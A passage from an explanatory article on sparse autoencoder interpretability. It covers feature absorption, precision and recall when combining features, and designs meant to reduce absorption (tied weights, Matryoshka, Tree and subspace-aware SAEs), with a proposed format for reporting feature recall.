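| | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 40 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
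| Feature B | 30 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Feature C | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Any of the three | 90 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Recall adds up to 0.9, but the false alarms add up too. The combined precision is the average of the three precisions, weighted by how often each feature fires, and it can be lower if the features overlap. Suppose three features all catch the same 40 cases and each has four false alarms of its own. Each has a precision of 0.91, but together they have 40 hits and 12 false alarms, so precision falls to 0.77 and recall doesn't improve.

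F1 is a lenient criterion for adding features. An extra feature raises F1 whenever the share of its new firings that are correct is more than half the current F1. For the combination in the table, that threshold is 43%, so a search for the best F1 would accept some features whose new firings are wrong more often than right.

Absorption makes such features common. For example, adding the "st" feature that takes over "stasis" would recover at least 306 of the main S feature's misses but could cause about 1,900 false alarms.

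### Finding the features to combine

The three features in the table are easy to combine because the table shows which cases each one catches. In practice, someone has to find features B and C among thousands of others. Features that cover separate cases rarely fire together, so knowing when feature A fires doesn't help find the other two.

Descriptions can help, but they are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best feature for telling whether something is in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it, just as searching for "starts with S" would miss the "short" feature.

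The remaining option is to take a set of cases collected without using the features, such as labelled texts or a list of words, and check which features fire on the cases that feature A misses. But this finds only features for the kinds of case in the collection. For example, English texts about living rooms would not reveal which feature responds to the French phrase.

Labels can also lead to the wrong features. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another feature, for strings of numbers, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78.

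Other features match the missed cases by luck. If feature A misses ten cases, and 1,000 unrelated features each fire on 5% of all texts, about 12 of them will on average fire on at least three of the ten. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much a large dictionary can contribute to such matches. When researchers fixed core parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest, its best single features detected concepts about as accurately as those of a fully trained SAE. Researchers who combine features should therefore choose them on one set of cases and measure recall on another.

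All this work needs about the same labels as training a linear probe. The main reason to prefer features is that people can inspect them. Inspecting the punctuation feature revealed a flaw in the dataset, though Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary probe was most active.

A single feature did better in one unusual case. It fired on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of those labels were wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature beat both the linear probe and an SAE probe with 128 features, though all three were about equally accurate overall. An SAE can't learn labeling mistakes because it trains without labels.

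### Letting more features fire

The simplest change to the training is to raise L0. This made Zhang and colleagues' first-letter features fire on the cases they had missed, but also made them much less precise.

Kantamneni and colleagues nevertheless got their best SAE probes from the SAEs with the highest L0, while width made little difference. This may be because a probe can combine 128 features and give some of them negative weights to cancel false alarms from others. A person reading one feature at a time can't do this. A high L0 therefore suits a researcher who has labels and plans to combine features, but not one who wants each feature to have a clear meaning.

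### Tied weights

In the toy models, absorption occurred only when a feature's encoder and decoder weights differed. The researchers who first described absorption therefore tried forcing each feature to use the same weights for both.

The "starts with S" feature then has to detect its cases with its own direction, $a$, and can't subtract the direction for "short", $b$. Its activation is 1 on both an ordinary S word and "short", so it can't turn off for one without turning off for the other. If the "short" feature still pointed along $a + b$, the reconstruction of "short" would contain the S direction twice, so it is better for the "short" feature to point along $b$ alone.

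The toy SAE learned exactly this. The researchers also put ten concepts into nine dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap. The SAE still recovered every direction, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect. The researchers hadn't yet tried the method on a real language model.

Whether tied weights prevent absorption may also depend on the type of SAE. The toy SAE penalized the summed size of its activations and had no learned thresholds. With a learned threshold, the parent feature's direction could shift slightly away from "short", to $a - 0.1b$ scaled to length 1. Its activation would be 0.995 on ordinary S words and 0.896 on "short", so a threshold of 0.95 would turn it off only on "short". The reconstruction error on ordinary S words would be about 0.01. Activations in a real model probably vary too much for such a narrow margin to work, but tied weights alone don't make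 absorption impossible in SAEs with learned thresholds.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to protect general features. The dictionary has an inner group of features inside a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, and the loss adds up the results:

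$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_{1:m}(x) \rVert_0 \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only. Versions that keep a fixed number of features active don't need the penalty term.

Suppose the inner group contains the "starts with S" feature but not the one for "short". On "short", the activation vector is $a + b$. If the S feature fires, the inner group leaves an error of 1. If it stays silent, the error is 2. Adding the penalties for both groups gives

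$$\text{S feature fires: } 1 + 3\lambda \qquad \text{S feature silent: } 2 + \lambda$$

Absorption now lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, whereas in an ordinary SAE any $\lambda$ above zero is enough. But the inner group is a small SAE, so hedging, where features mix correlated concepts, is probably more common there.

On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the Matryoshka SAE had the best average F1 score of the designs compared, even though it reconstructed the data poorly. It did worse at low L0, apparently because many of its features never fired.

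Results for Matryoshka SAEs on language models are mixed. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, tested layer 5 of GPT-2 small with about 24,000 features and an L0 between 32 and 80. Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than an ordinary top-K SAE at every setting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, used layer 7 of the same model, with about the same number of features and an L0 of 120. The Matryoshka SAE was not the best of their three conventional designs on first letters. Its advantage may depend on the layer, the L0 or the length of training.

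Less absorption hasn't clearly produced better detectors either. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, with Matryoshka the newest. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Tian and colleagues found that recall on texts like a feature's own examples falls slightly as width increases in Matryoshka SAEs too.

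### Tree SAEs

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each specific feature $c$ may have a parent $p$, and it can fire only if the parent does:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A "short" feature with "starts with S" as its parent couldn't take over the word "short" from the parent, because it can fire only when the parent does. No one specifies which features belong together. During training, a program regularly moves features that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or reconstruct their cases badly. The loss also rewards each level for reconstructing the vector together with the levels above it, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

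Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. With a smaller dictionary of about 6,000 features, they also had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs. Their main drawback is that many features never fire.

The rule guarantees that a parent fires on all of its children's cases, but not that their meanings are related. In one Tree SAE, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Another feature had no recognisable meaning but fired on 20% of all tokens, so it easily covered the cases of many narrower features. Such a parent has perfect recall for its supposed children but is useless for interpreting them. To find real pairs, Cao and colleagues also check that the parent's direction helps to reconstruct the child's concept.

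The rule could also create new misses. A feature at the fourth level can fire only if all three features above it do. If each of those three independently missed 10% of its cases, the fourth feature's recall would be at most $0.9^3$, or 73%.

### Groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some concepts get split because one direction isn't enough to represent them. In several language models, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. If a feature points towards January, its activation for each month is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that month and January. The activation is positive for November to March and zero or negative for the other seven months. If this circle were the model's only information about months, the feature's recall for "month" would be 5 out of 12, or 42%.

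Covering the rest would take more directions. An SAE that activates one feature at a time needs 32 features to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius, although two coordinates are enough if they can be used together.

Their subspace-aware SAE therefore replaces single features with groups of six directions. It computes six numbers for each group, measures the group's strength by the length of the vector they form, and keeps the 20 strongest of the 4,096 groups. On the circle of months, the cosine shrinks in magnitude as the sine grows, so the vector's length stays the same and the group fires on all twelve months.

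These are the results on GPT-2 small, compared with the best of three conventional designs on each measure:

| | Subspace-aware SAE | Best conventional SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First letters: cases fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Ten word families: average absorption | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling family members apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for predicting firings from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |
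| Model's prediction quality preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Part of the improvement on the word families, which include weekdays, countries, colours and animals, comes from scoring a whole group as one unit while scoring a conventional SAE one feature at a time. With groups of two directions instead of six, average absorption was 43.4%, hardly better than the best conventional SAE. Group size mattered much less on first letters, where the test scored single directions in every SAE.

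The fourth row shows the risk of choosing SAEs by description scores alone. The subspace-aware SAE had the least absorption but the lowest score. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group with several related meanings is harder to describe. One group, for example, fires on days, months, years and seasons. It may catch nearly every month, but a researcher who wants only months has to train another classifier on its six numbers.

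A group of features can still miss some of the information the model uses. In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's directions from the activations cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in sentences that called for one. Removing random directions left it at 86%. The drop shows that the group affects the prediction, but the remaining probability suggests that the model also has information about months outside those directions.

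### What first-letter tests leave out

Most of the evidence for these designs is about absorption of first letters. A word's first letter can be read from a single token, each letter is shared by thousands of words, and there is no doubt about which words qualify. The ten word families widen the test, but they are also lists of words. Sarcasm and harmful requests can depend on a whole passage, and people disagree about what counts as either. An SAE that keeps its "starts with S" feature intact may still have a harmful-request feature that works only in English.

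An SAE can also have low absorption and still have low recall. The main letter features in Zhang and colleagues' sparsest ReLU SAEs missed many cases that no other feature absorbed. To show that a new design recovers missed cases, researchers would have to count hits and misses for the same concepts in the old and new SAEs, at the same width and L0. They would also need to report precision, since a feature that fires on everything has perfect recall.

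### Reporting both sides for each feature

A two-sided evaluation would put a feature's recall next to its intruder score. For the volcano feature, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Volcano feature |
|---|---|
| Intruder score | 90% in 50 trials (guessing gives 20%) |
| Reference concept | The text mentions a volcano |
| Source of cases | 100 texts found by hand among 10,000 web pages |
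| What counts as firing | Activation above zero on any token |
| Recall | 38% (95% confidence interval 29% to 48%) |
| Recall by type of text | News reports 38 of 40, all other texts 0 of 60 |
| SAE | Width 16,384, L0 of 50 |

A narrower reference concept, such as news reports of eruptions, would give a much higher recall. The source also matters, because English texts can't reveal misses in French and labels can be wrong, as in the grammar dataset.

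The breakdown by type is often more useful than the total. A feature that misses 62% of cases at random may still detect most long texts, but one that misses every travel guide needs a different label or a second feature to cover those cases. The table should include width and L0 because a feature with the same label in another SAE of the same model may have a very different recall.

When no independent collection of cases exists, a researcher can have a language model write texts similar to the feature's examples, as Tian and colleagues did. The table should then list the reference concept as "texts like the feature's own examples". If nobody has tested the feature on cases chosen without looking at its firings, the table should list recall as "not measured".
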